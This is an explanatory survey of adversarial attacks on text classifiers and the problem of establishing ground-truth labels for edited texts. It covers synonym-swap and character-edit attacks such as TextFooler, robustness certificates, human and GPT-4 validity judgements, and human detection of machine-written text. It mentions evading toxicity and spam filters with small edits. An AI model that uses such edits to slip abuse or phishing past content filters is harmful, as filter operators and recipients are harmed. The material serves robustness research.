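# Ground truth and robustness guarantees for adversarial examples in text classifiers

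## What counts as an adversarial text

A text classifier is a program that gives a piece of writing one label from a fixed list. Examples include spam filters, toxicity filters on comment sections, and systems that sort film reviews into positive and negative. Most classifiers today are neural networks trained on labelled examples. They do well on ordinary text but can fail on text that somebody has edited to make them fail, even if the edit is tiny. In *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (natural language processing), Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022) mention that extra full stops and spaces between words were enough to lower the scores from Perspective, Google's tool for rating the toxicity of comments. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) give an example with a smaller edit. A classifier built on the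 language model BERT correctly labelled the review "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but switched to positive when "film" became "films".

Researchers call such an edited input an adversarial example, or an adversarial text when the input is writing. The idea developed in image recognition, and part of it fits language badly.

### The definition

The definition of an adversarial text uses a classifier f, an original text x, its correct label y and an edited version x′. It also needs a perturbation set S(x), which contains all the edited versions of x that an attacker may submit, and an oracle O, an idealised judge that gives the true label of any possible input. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018), a paper about images, allows the oracle to be either a human decision-maker or the unknown function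 from inputs to labels that learning theory assumes. Nobody can run the unknown function, and people disagree, so in practice every study replaces the oracle with a rule for assigning labels, such as giving x′ the original label y.

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, give the definition for text. Slightly rearranged, it calls a text x′ from S(x) adversarial when three conditions hold:

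1. f(x) = y. The classifier gets the original right.
2. O(x′) = y. The edit leaves the correct label as it was.
3. f(x′) ≠ y. The classifier gets the edited text wrong.

Without the requirement on the original, an attacker could take credit for texts that f gets wrong anyway. Running the classifier twice and comparing its answers with y is enough to check f(x) and f(x′). It is no help with O(x′), and most of the trouble in this field comes from there. An edited text that keeps its correct label is valid. (An edit can also fail the other way round, changing the correct label while the prediction stays put; that makes an obstinate example.)

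The running example is a short film review, "A moving film from start to finish," whose correct label is positive. Three edits each change only the second word. A synonym swap gives "A touching film from start to finish," a typing error gives "A movnig film from start to finish," and a swap that changes the sentiment gives "A boring film from start to finish." Suppose f labels the original positive and all three edited versions negative. The versions with the synonym and the typing error are adversarial texts, because any reader would still take them as praise. The "boring" version is not, because it is a bad review and f labels it correctly. A program that logs every changed prediction as a successful attack would count three successful attacks instead of two.

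### Why "imperceptible" does not carry over

In the standard image attack, the attacker slightly changes the value of each pixel so that, for example, a classifier labels a panda as a gibbon even though the picture still looks like a panda. To keep the change invisible, the attacker keeps every pixel's change below a threshold. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, points out that such limits are easy to compute and track what people perceive. They also preserve the correct label, since it stays the same if nobody can see a difference between the two pictures.

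The definition of an adversarial example has never required the perturbation to be invisible. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to cause a mistake, and treats it as an assumption that a small perturbation leaves the true class unchanged. Keeping the perturbation invisible was an easy way to make that assumption safe.

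There is no way to change a word by one per cent, and two different sequences of text are, as Morris and colleagues put it, "never entirely indistinguishable". Letters from another alphabet can look the same on a screen, but comparing the character codes reveals the difference. Text research has therefore mostly used two substitutes for indistinguishability. Either the edited text should look much like the original, as it does after a typing error that readers easily correct, or it should mean the same.

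Morris and colleagues sort the limits on attackers into four families and illustrate them by altering Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks the limit on meaning, and "Shall I compares thee" breaks the limit on grammar. Writing "5umm3r's" and garbling "compare" even more heavily breaks the limit on overlap, or how many characters the two texts share. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning and grammar but may make a reader suspect tampering, which is the concern of the fourth limit. Which limits matter depends on the attacker. Someone trying to get a plagiarised paper past a checker needs good grammar, while someone sharing an illegal PDF doesn't need to hide the alterations, because the readers know about them and don't mind.

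An edit can preserve a text's correct label without preserving its meaning, though the literature often conflates the two. "A funny film from start to finish" does not mean what the original review means, but it is still positive, so researchers who require only validity would keep the edit, while those who require preserved meaning would reject it. Preserved meaning is therefore usually the stricter requirement, but not always. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

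Meaning is also hard to measure. Many attacks use a second neural network to score how similar two sentences are, and its scores are sometimes wrong. In an example from Morris, the classifier predicts whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence is "Two bearded men sit side by side." The attack changed the second from "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down", and the classifier correctly switched from "entailment" to "contradiction". The similarity network scored the edit at 0.93, high enough to pass as meaning-preserving, so a standard attack would have recorded the correct prediction as an error.

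### Perturbation sets and two ways of counting edits

Attackers can change characters, words or whole sentences. Formal work on robustness, however, needs a precisely defined perturbation set, and most of this work uses one of three designs.

The first is the synonym list. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, start from word vectors, lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together, and use a version adjusted to push antonyms apart. An attacker may replace any or all of the words in a text, each with one of its eight nearest neighbours, provided the neighbour lies within a set distance and a language model does not assign the result a much lower probability than the original. With eight alternatives for each of its seven words, the running review would have 9⁷ versions, about 4.8 million. Reviews in IMDB, a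 standard collection of film reviews, can run to hundreds of words, and they have a median of 10³¹ versions under the paper's rules. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, still use up to eight neighbours from the same kind of adjusted vectors.

Which words count as synonyms depends on the source used. *S-GBT* (2026) tests its defence against three attacks, which take their synonyms from the lexical database WordNet, from adjusted word vectors, and from HowNet, which breaks words down into small units of meaning. A chain of similar words can also connect words with opposite meanings. Jia and colleagues looked at what would happen if a model treated neighbouring words as identical, along with the neighbours of those neighbours and so on. Out of a vocabulary of 50,000 words, 19,122 fell into a single class, which included "good", "bad", "excellent"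 and "terrible". An attacker who swaps the same word repeatedly can move along such a chain, so Jia and colleagues define the allowed swaps from the original text and forbid a second swap of the same word.

Another design drops the list and limits the number of replaced words. *CluCERT* (2025) defines its guarantee over all texts within a given Hamming distance of the original. Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two sequences of equal length differ, counted here in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model takes as input. Any token can be used as a replacement.

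Hamming distance cannot handle an inserted or missing character, because every later character shifts by one place. Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, can handle both. It is the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. A recursive algorithm computes it by comparing the first characters of the two strings, x and x′. If they match, it drops both and adds nothing to the distance. If they differ, it adds one to the smallest distance remaining after any of three edits to x: deleting its first character, inserting the first character of x′ at the front, or replacing its first character with that of x′. When one string runs out, the algorithm adds the number of characters left in the other.

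"Stale" and "tales" differ at all five positions, so their Hamming distance is 5. Their edit distance is 2, because deleting the "s" at the front of "stale" and adding one at the end gives "tales".

In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) consider all texts within k character edits of the original. In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) count edits in tokens and let the user choose which types of edit are allowed. The distance from one text to another can therefore differ from the distance back, since a text shortened by deletions can't be restored by deletions alone. They also explain formally why they don't use image methods, which is that the usual measures of pixel change compare arrays of one fixed size, while texts vary in length.

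With both distances in hand, the three edits of the film review look like this:

| Version of the review | Correct label | Words replaced | Character edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A **moving** film from start to finish. | positive | 0 | 0 |
| A **touching** film from start to finish. | positive | 1 | 4 |
| A **movnig** film from start to finish. | positive | 1 | 2 |
| A **boring** film from start to finish. | negative | 1 | 2 |

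Counting word edits does not separate the three versions, and counting character edits is worse because the harmless synonym is furthest from the original. A limit of one character edit excludes all three versions. A limit of two or three allows the typing error and the reversal, and a limit of four allows all three, so no limit allows both harmless edits while excluding "boring". A text with the same correct label as x can therefore be further from x than a text with a different label, which Chen and colleagues call distance-oracle misalignment, a term they take from work on images.

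A synonym list handles this case if whoever made it did not list "boring" as a substitute for "moving". The substitution is then ruled out by a person's judgement about the words, which the distance could not replace. Synonym lists also don't include misspellings such as "movnig".

### Measuring robustness

The easiest figure to obtain is the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified texts for which an attack finds an edit that changes the prediction. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 reviews right and an attack changes the prediction on 630 of those. The attack success rate is 70%. The classifier is still right on 270 of the 1,000 reviews, so its accuracy under attack is 27%. Papers differ on the denominator for accuracy under attack. *S-GBT* includes only texts the model got right before the attack, which would make the same result 30%.

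An attack success rate measures one attack on one classifier, so a low rate may only mean that the attack was poor or suited a different kind of model. *JevAdvBench* (2026) reports that the classic edits to a single text, such as synonym swaps, "barely move" a recent decision model called Jev.

Researchers want to know a classifier's robust accuracy, the share of texts it classifies correctly under every edit in the perturbation set, with y treated as the correct label throughout. For IMDB reviews under synonym swaps, computing this directly would mean running the classifier on roughly 10³¹ versions of a typical review. That is infeasible, so researchers bound robust accuracy from above and below.

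Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because an attack tries only some of the texts in S(x). If the classifier is right on all of S(x), no attack confined to this set can succeed, so every robust text survives. Some texts that are not robust also survive, because the search missed an edit that would have worked. A stronger attack brings accuracy under attack down towards robust accuracy. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) makes the same argument for images.

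The lower side comes from certificates. A certificate is a proof that the prediction for a given text is the same throughout its perturbation set. Where the set depends on a number of edits, the largest number that the proof covers is the certified radius. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier gets right and for which a certificate exists at the stated radius. Each of those texts is robust by proof. Others may be robust without anyone having managed to prove it. In the vocabulary of Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, a certificate is sound but not complete, so failing to certify a text does not show that an attacker can break it. Putting the two sides together:

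certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

This holds only if all three figures refer to the same test texts and the same perturbation set. An attack that measures each new swap from the already altered text can produce texts outside a set defined from the original, and its successes on those texts don't measure robust accuracy within the set.

The smaller the gap between the two bounds, the more precisely we know a model's robust accuracy. Jia and colleagues measured both bounds on 1,000 IMDB reviews for a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring words through small sliding filters. After ordinary training, its accuracy was 7.9% under attack and 0.1% certified, so it was clearly fragile. When they trained it to make the certificates succeed, the figures were 75.0% and 74.2%, which puts its robust accuracy within a one-point range. When they instead added randomly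 edited reviews to the training data, the figures were 35.2% and 0.3%. That network's robust accuracy could be anywhere between those two figures, and they allow that either a weak attack or a loose proof might explain the gap.

Gaps of that size persist. Xie and Alanwar can only place the robust accuracy of their ordinarily trained IMDB models under synonym swaps between 0% and about 50%. Certified accuracy also falls quickly as the perturbation set grows. On AG-News, a collection of news items sorted by topic, Abad Rocamora and colleagues certify 38.80% of texts against one character edit and 13.93% against two.

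## How a changed text gets its correct label

In sentiment classification, which supplies most of the evidence, researchers replace the oracle with one of three rules for labeling an edited text. They keep the original label if the text passes automatic checks, ask readers to label it afresh, or ask a language model to judge it. The choice matters. Readers in one study gave the original label to 86% of the texts edited by the TextFooler attack, while raters in another accepted only about 18% as valid.

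### Inheriting the original label

To apply this rule, a researcher needs the original text, its label, the edited text and some automatic checks. The researcher gives the original label to any edited text that passes every check and discards the rest. The rule takes little compute, which is necessary because an attack on a long text may try thousands of edits.

TextFooler swaps a text's most influential words for near-synonyms until the prediction changes. It checks meaning in two ways, both using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction and equals 1 when the directions are identical. The first check compares the vectors of each new word and the word it replaces, which must score at least 0.5. The edited text must also score high enough against the original, using vectors from the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), a network that turns a sentence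 into a single vector.

Some edits pass both checks and still reverse the correct label. Morris and colleagues cite a negative review that calls a film "always watchable yet hardly memorable". TextFooler changed "hardly" to "just", the classifier switched to positive, and this counted as a successful attack. In another film review, "riveting" became "baffling".

Morris and colleagues measured how common such failures are by checking the output of TextFooler and of GeneticAttack, which evolves a population of edited texts, against the kinds of limits they had defined. Crowd workers compared each original with its edited version and rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. The researchers wanted an average of at least 4 ("agree"), but TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. A grammar checker found more errors in the edited text than in the original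 for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of GeneticAttack's.

They also warn about asking how "similar" two texts are, as earlier studies often did. People tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if the meaning has changed.

Morris and colleagues then built TFAdjusted, which searches exactly as TextFooler does but applies stricter checks. They chose the thresholds by asking people about pairs of words and pairs of passages. The minimum similarity went up to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, the latter measured with a different encoder based on BERT, and the grammar checker now rejected any edit that added an error. Against BERT classifiers, the results were as follows:

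| Dataset | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Attack success, TextFooler | Attack success, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The word threshold caused most of the drop in the success rate. Removing it raised the success rate back to 87.1% on IMDB and 74.6% on Yelp, whereas removing the grammar check added at most about one percentage point on the three datasets.

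Morris and colleagues conclude that models are fairly robust to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. But preserving meaning is usually a stricter requirement than validity, so some of the successful attacks that TFAdjusted's constraints ruled out were probably valid. In one of their randomly chosen examples, TextFooler changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film" in a lukewarm review labelled negative. Most readers would presumably still call the review negative, yet TFAdjusted found no permitted edit for it. The rate of valid attacks on Rotten Tomatoes is therefore probably between 10.6% and 86.6%, a range too wide to be a useful estimate.

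Loose checks can also make one attack look better than another. TextFooler's inventors had reported higher success rates than GeneticAttack's, but this apparent lead came from looser checks. When Morris and colleagues ran both searches under the same checks, GeneticAttack succeeded more often, by 95.0% to 91.1% with TextFooler's checks and by 12.0% to 10.6% with the strict ones, though it needed far more queries to the classifier.

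### Fooling the similarity model

An edit can fool the similarity network as well as the classifier f. The network gives the original text x and the edited text x′ a similarity score S(x, x′), and ε is the lowest score that passes. A standard attack records a success when f(x′) differs from f(x) and S(x, x′) ≥ ε. Morris calls an edited text that fools the similarity network a second-order adversarial example, whether or not it also fools the classifier. A first-order example is one that S correctly passes and f misclassifies. The edit that turned two seated men into standing women was a second-order example.

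Morris attacked S directly to test how easily it can be fooled. The program replaced at least three words with antonyms from WordNet, keeping only replacements that the language model GPT-2 rated as plausible in context. The attack succeeded if S still scored the result above ε. One review said a film "may please those who love movies that blare with pop songs". After the attack, it said the film might "displease those who hate" such movies, and it referred to old science fiction fans instead of young ones. USE gave the two versions a similarity score of 0.92.

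Morris also ran an ordinary synonym attack on classifiers, with the same similarity model as its check, and compared the two success rates at each value of ε. A good check accepts many synonym edits at values of ε where it accepts few antonym edits. The comparison gives a score from 0 to 1. USE scored between 0.38 and 0.73 across nine combinations of classifier and dataset, and BERTScore, which compares two texts token by token, scored lower in all nine. Yet BERTScore had been better than USE at recognising paraphrases in a dataset built from scrambled sentences, so a good result on a paraphrase test does not guarantee a good check.

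At any given threshold, the synonym attack succeeded more than twice as often as the antonym attack. Morris takes this to suggest that most published adversarial examples may be first-order. The evidence is indirect. Morris counted every successful synonym attack as first-order without asking readers whether the meaning had stayed the same, and WordNet lists synonyms for every sense of a word, including senses that don't fit the sentence. The ratio only compares how often the two attacks succeeded, so it doesn't estimate how many inherited labels are wrong.

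A researcher can avoid second-order examples by limiting edit distance, which is computed without a neural network that could be fooled. But a small edit can still change the correct label, as "moving" and "boring" are only two character edits apart. In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) therefore treat keeping the label as a separate requirement from similarity and fluency, and argue that only people can check it. The automatic checks they tried for the other properties also had problems, as a BERT model trained to recognise acceptable sentences accepted incoherent strings of words.

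### Asking readers again

Under this rule, readers get the edited text and the list of possible labels, and each chooses a label. The weakness is that readers also disagree with the dataset's labels on unedited text, so a study of edited texts needs unedited ones for comparison.

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) is the largest such study covered here, with 378 adult participants. Of these, 178 came through universities, LinkedIn and similar channels, and the other 200 through a paid crowdsourcing platform. The edited texts came from nine word-replacement attacks, and all had succeeded against classifiers trained on reviews from IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes or Yelp. No text was longer than 50 words.

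In the first part of the questionnaire, each participant saw five edited texts and five originals, one at a time in mixed order, and never saw two versions of the same text. They labeled each text positive or negative, rated how clear its meaning was, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. In later parts, they looked for the altered words and compared edited texts with their originals.

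Participants gave the dataset's label to 88.78% of the originals and 71.86% of the edited texts. The attacks varied widely:

| Attack | Edited texts given the original label |
|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% |
| FGA | 84.2% |
| PWWS | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% |
| PSO | 63.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% |
| CLARE | 55.4% |

The top four did not differ significantly from the originals. The figures for BAE and CLARE are close to the 50% expected from guessing randomly between two labels.

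The source of the replacement words probably explains much of the spread. BAE, CLARE and BERT-Attack use a language model to fill a gap in the sentence, and a word that fits the gap can differ in meaning from the original. For example, "hate" can replace "like" in "I like this movie". TextFooler and FGA choose words using word vectors adjusted to keep antonyms apart. Neither the number of altered words nor the participants' command of English had a detectable effect on whether they gave the original label.

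Participants disagreed with the dataset's label on 28.14% of the edited texts and 11.22% of the originals. The difference of 16.92 percentage points, or about 60% of the disagreement on edited texts, is an estimate of how much the edits caused.

This remainder is still not the share of invalid texts, because a reader who misreads a reversed review lands back on the original label by accident. Suppose that a share q of the edits cleanly reverse the sentiment, and that readers misjudge 11.22% of all texts, edited or not. The share of edited texts that get the original label is then

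(1 − q) × 0.8878 + q × 0.1122.

Setting this equal to 0.7186 gives a q of about 22%. If the harmful edits instead leave a review so muddled that readers guess, half of those guesses match the original label, and q is about 44%.

The percentages are equally consistent with edits that reversed the reviews and edits that muddled them. The edits did muddle the texts at least somewhat, since participants rated the clarity of edited texts at 2.60 out of 4 on average, against 3.44 for originals. Having several readers judge each text could separate the two cases, because a clear majority would choose the other label for a reversed review, while readers would be split over a muddled one. But Tonni, Faustini and Dras point out in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* that almost all the texts in this study have only one judgement each.

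### The same label or the same meaning?

A year later, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models*, reported much worse results for some of the same attacks. TextFooler's success rate fell from 98.8% to 17.8% once human raters had removed the invalid examples, which means that they accepted about 18% of its successes. The two studies share four attacks:

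| Attack | Given the original label (Dyrmishi and colleagues) | Meaning preserved, from 1 to 4 (Dyrmishi and colleagues) | Accepted as valid (Zhou and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 | 18% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 2.67 | 31% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 | 33% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 | 12% |

Both teams use the word "validity", but they measured it differently. Dyrmishi and colleagues asked for a label, while Zhou and colleagues had five of their paper's own authors score, from 1 to 5, how much of the original's meaning the edited text kept. The scorers saw the original alongside the edited text, with the altered words marked. In one example, "smart and fun , but far more witty than it is wise" became "smart and funny , but not more funny than it is wise". The edited version scored 3 for meaning, though a reader asked only for the sentiment might well have called both versions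 positive.

The best evidence that the question matters comes from within the earlier study. When Dyrmishi and colleagues showed participants the edited texts beside their originals and asked about meaning, TextFooler scored 2.47 out of 4, somewhere between "somehow" and "almost" preserved. So the same pool of participants, looking at the same attack on the same datasets, mostly gave its texts the original label and was lukewarm about their meaning. (They judged different texts in the two parts, and the meaning question came with the original in view.)

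When ratings are middling, the share of texts counted as valid also depends heavily on the minimum score required. Zhou and colleagues do not state the minimum score for the examples their human raters judged, but they show the effect with an automatic judge. TextFooler's success rate against a BERT classifier on Rotten Tomatoes was 93.9% before filtering, 50.3% when edited texts had to score at least 2, and 16.0% when they had to score at least 3.

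Differences in the data look less important. With the same automatic judge and a pass mark of 3, TextFooler's figure was between 16.0% and 19.2% on all four sentiment datasets. Heavier edits can't explain the gap either, because Dyrmishi and colleagues deliberately included many texts with up to 40% of the words changed, which should have made their results worse, if anything.

Still, the question raters were asked can't explain the whole gap. TextFooler beats PWWS on both of Dyrmishi and colleagues' measures, including the one about meaning, yet Zhou and colleagues' raters accepted a larger share of PWWS's examples. A difference in the texts, the settings or the raters must have reversed that order. The raters knew what the project was about, and marking the altered words draws attention to the places where something might be wrong. Neither paper separates these influences. Most of the gap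 between 86% and 18% seems to come from asking about meaning and from the choice of pass mark, with an unknown remainder due to the setting.

Some labels do not depend on whether an edited text stays close to the original. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*, used TextFooler on a classifier that predicts whether a man or a woman wrote a customer review. Editing a review cannot change who wrote the original, but readers rated the edited reviews 2.82 on average, on a scale from 1 for "very close" to the original to 5 for "very different".

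### Asking a language model

Human raters are slow and expensive, so Zhou and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate the edits. They gave it the original text, the edited text with the altered words in brackets, and the human raters' instructions. It returned a short analysis and a score from 1 to 5. They then trained a much smaller model, AVLLM, on about 13,000 of these judgements. AVLLM is light enough to check edits while an attack is running.

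GPT-4's scores gave overall success rates close to those based on human ratings. TextFooler's success rate was 20.0% with GPT-4's scores and 17.8% with human ratings, while BAE's was 13.3% and 11.7%. On individual texts, GPT-4 gave the same score as people 72% of the time and AVLLM did so 86% of the time, and both were within one point 99% of the time. Even a one-point difference matters, though, because it can decide whether a text passes. Moving the pass mark by one point cut TextFooler's success rate on Rotten Tomatoes by two thirds.

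Using a model to steer an attack brings back second-order examples, because the search favours edits that the model overrates. Zhou and colleagues' results give a rough estimate of the effect. When they required edits on Rotten Tomatoes to score at least 3 with AVLLM, the attacks succeeded on 52.3% of texts on average. Counting only the successes that GPT-4 also accepted lowered the rate to 37.8%, so GPT-4 rejected more than a quarter of what AVLLM had approved. Some of those rejections may be GPT-4's own mistakes. AVLLM still filtered edits much better than the attacks' default checks, under which GPT-4 rejected about 70% of the successes.

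Some of the edits that AVLLM approved are hard to defend. One changed a review's description of a show from "really wasn't worth seeing" to "almost wasn't needed seeing".

Both judges are old. The GPT-4 version dates from 2023, and AVLLM has only 1.1 billion parameters. Newer models should make fewer mistakes of this kind, but researchers would still have to choose whether to ask about meaning or about the label. A model that is good at one question may not be good at a related one. When Tonni and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict how suspicious people would find a text, the spread of its scores suggested that it was better at detecting which texts a program had altered than at predicting people's suspicion.

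### When readers disagree

A common remedy for unreliable readers is to ask several and take the majority. Suppose that five readers each pick the correct label 70% of the time, independently of one another. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84.

Five mediocre readers thus make one fairly good one, and more readers would do better still.

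The calculation assumes that the readers' errors are independent, which is doubtful because all five read the same altered word. If they all overlook the "just" in "just memorable", they will all choose the same wrong label. Suppose that every reader mislabels the same fifth of the texts, and that on the rest each is independently right 87.5% of the time. Each reader is still right on 70% of texts overall, but the majority of five is now right on only 79%, and adding more readers can't raise that above 80%.

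Arguably, readers can't all be wrong about sentiment, because a review is positive if people take it as positive. A unanimous vote would then settle the label, and "shared error" would be the wrong name for their agreement. This argument is weaker when the label depends on something besides the reader's impression, such as whether one sentence follows logically from another.

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues built the AdvGLUE benchmark by requiring a clear majority of human votes for the original label. They applied 14 attack methods to five language tasks, including sentiment and logical inference. They kept only edits that fooled all three of the models used to build the benchmark, and word-level edits could change no more than 15% of the words. Trained crowd workers then labelled the remaining examples. Only around 10% of the generated examples received at least four of five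 votes for the original label.

That is a large drop from the 72% in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, and the voting rule explains only some of it. If five independent readers each gave the original label with a probability of 0.72, about 57% of texts would get at least four votes. Harder tasks and different attacks must account for part of the rest. The filter for edits that fool several models may also have lowered the figure. An edit that reverses a review's sentiment will change the prediction of every competent model, so a search for edits that work on all of them will tend to collect invalid ones.

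Wang and colleagues removed the examples that failed the vote, and models still did badly on the rest. ELECTRA, one of the strongest, dropped from an average score of 93.16 on the ordinary tasks to 41.69. This is better evidence of real errors than a raw attack success rate, because people had confirmed the labels. However, the benchmark covers only texts on which people largely agree, and doesn't establish how a classifier should treat the others.

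Researchers can instead keep the readers' votes as a distribution. If eight readers out of ten call a review positive, its label is 80% positive and 20% negative. Suppose an edit changes this to 50% and 50%. A majority vote would now be tied, and a label inherited from the original text would still be "positive", but the distribution records a shift of 30 points. Researchers can decide how large a shift to tolerate before they call the edit invalid. They can also score the classifier by comparing its probabilities with the readers' votes, so that it receives only a small penalty for being uncertain about a text on which readers disagree.

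Estimating a label distribution takes many readers. If the true share of readers who would choose a label is 80%, an estimate from ten readers has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so even a shift of 30 points could be partly chance. Label distributions also fit poorly with the usual definitions of robust and certified accuracy, which need a single correct label y for each text. To use those measures, researchers have to turn the distribution back into one label or, like Wang and colleagues, leave out the contested texts.

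### Whether an attack must also look natural

Some researchers want an adversarial text to pass as ordinary writing as well as keep its label. Most of the attacks in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study did badly by that standard. Participants thought a computer had altered 60.33% of the edited texts and 21.43% of the originals, and the rate was at least 46% for every attack. They were more suspicious of texts whose meaning was less clear, flagging 86.8% of the edited texts they rated least clear and 25.5% of those they rated clearest.

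Morris and colleagues had found something similar on a smaller scale. Judges could tell TextFooler's texts from real ones with 69.2% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. With TFAdjusted, accuracy fell to 58.8%. Later papers sometimes quote the 69.2% figure as the share of edited texts that judges flagged, but that share was 57%.

A yes-or-no question doesn't measure how unsure people are. Tonni and colleagues asked readers to rate film reviews, some original and some edited by one of four attacks, on a scale from 1 (very confident that a person wrote the text without computer alteration) to 5 (very confident that a computer had altered it). Originals averaged 2.05 and edited texts 2.42, so readers leaned towards "human" for both. TextFooler's edits averaged 2.24, which was not significantly different from the originals. BAE's edits drew the most suspicion, averaging 2.68, slightly more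 than those of an attack that makes typing errors.

These results look milder than Dyrmishi and colleagues', but the comparison again depends on the cut-off. Readers suspected 27% of the edited texts if only scores of 4 and 5 count as suspicion, and 71% if every score above 1 counts. Tonni and colleagues regard the 71% as closer to the 60% in the earlier study. With that cut-off, though, readers also suspected 61% of the originals, nearly three times the share in the earlier study, so the two studies don't really agree.

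The readers also disagreed with one another. Only 43 of the 315 texts with three ratings each got the same rating from all three people. Three native speakers recruited from among the researchers' colleagues disagreed slightly more than the paid crowd workers, so carelessness among the crowd workers doesn't seem to be the reason. Disagreement, measured as the average distance from the middle rating, was exactly as large as before in the later study of closeness, where readers compared changed film reviews with their originals side by side.

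The argument for requiring natural text is that some attacks must fool a person after they get past a machine. A phishing email that evades the spam filter is useless if its odd vocabulary makes the recipient suspicious, and a fake review has to persuade customers. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that an unnatural text has little effect in such settings, even if it fools the classifier. Attackers can also make their edits less suspicious. Tonni and colleagues added a limit on predicted suspicion to TextFooler and asked people which of two edited versions looked more human. In 18 of 23 pairs, they chose the version made under the limit.

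According to Tonni and colleagues, Yangyi Chen and colleagues argued in 2022 that in realistic attacks, the attacker often doesn't need to hide the changes to a text. Someone trying to get abuse past a filter for offensive content only needs the victim to understand it. An insult with full stops between its letters looks odd but is still insulting. If the filter lets it through, the filter has failed, and a study that discarded the text as unnatural would miss the failure.

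The disagreement over naturalness is about what attackers want, and it need not affect the label. If readers still understand a clumsily edited message as abuse, the correct label is still "abuse". Researchers should therefore treat naturalness as another limit on the perturbation set, one they can impose for phishing and drop for insults.

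## Labelling generated text that readers cannot recognise

Readers' judgements are a reasonable ground truth for whether a review is positive, but not for whether a language model wrote it. Who wrote the review is settled before anyone reads it, so even a unanimous panel can get it wrong.

### Readers at chance

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgments of news fragments from 1,054 people. For each fragment, participants used three sliders to indicate whether a person or a machine had written it, whether the story was legitimate or fake, and how well they knew the topic. Many earlier studies asked only whether an item was "real", which mixes up the first two questions, since a model can report a true story and people often write false ones.

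The machine-written fragments came from three versions of GPT and from Llama 2, Gemma and Mistral. On a scale from 0 ("certainly machine") to 1 ("certainly human"), the average score for each model fell between 0.44 and 0.55. Human-written fragments scored about the same, and the difference of 0.04 standard deviations was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). Models with 7 billion parameters were as hard to recognise as GPT-4o.

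About 98% of the fragments in the study were machine-written, which participants did not know. If the judgments divided in the same proportion, only about 46 of them concerned human writing, too few to rule out a modest ability to tell the difference. The reported totals are also inconsistent, because the paper gives a minimum of five fragments per person, but 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people is an average of 2.2. Large differences between readers can occur even when the average is near the middle of the slider, and people who called themselves more familiar with fake news tended to judge the source more accurately (a correlation of 0.35).

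Other studies also found that readers struggle to recognise AI-written text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged AI-written self-presentations with 50–52% accuracy, and a poetry study in which readers were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Training raised accuracy on GPT-3 text only to about 55%. Teaching experience helps a little, if at all. In a study listed in the systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic excerpts and 64% of human ones.

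### Practised readers

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, found a group of readers who are very good at recognising generated text. The study used 300 non-fiction articles in five batches of 60. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and language models wrote the other half to the same titles and subtitles. Annotators judged whether each article was human-written or generated, rated their confidence and explained their judgement in a paragraph.

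Four annotators who did not use language models for writing flagged 56.7% of the AI-written articles in the first batch, but also about 52% of the human ones. They were close to guessing, though their average confidence was 4.03 out of 5. Five annotators who often used the models for writing and editing flagged 92.7% of the AI-written articles and 3.3% of the human ones. Only these five went on to the other batches, and their majority vote was wrong on one of the 300 articles. The vote was right on every article in the batch of paraphrased articles. It was also right on every article in a batch for which the researchers had asked the five which clues they looked for, then told the model to avoid those clues.

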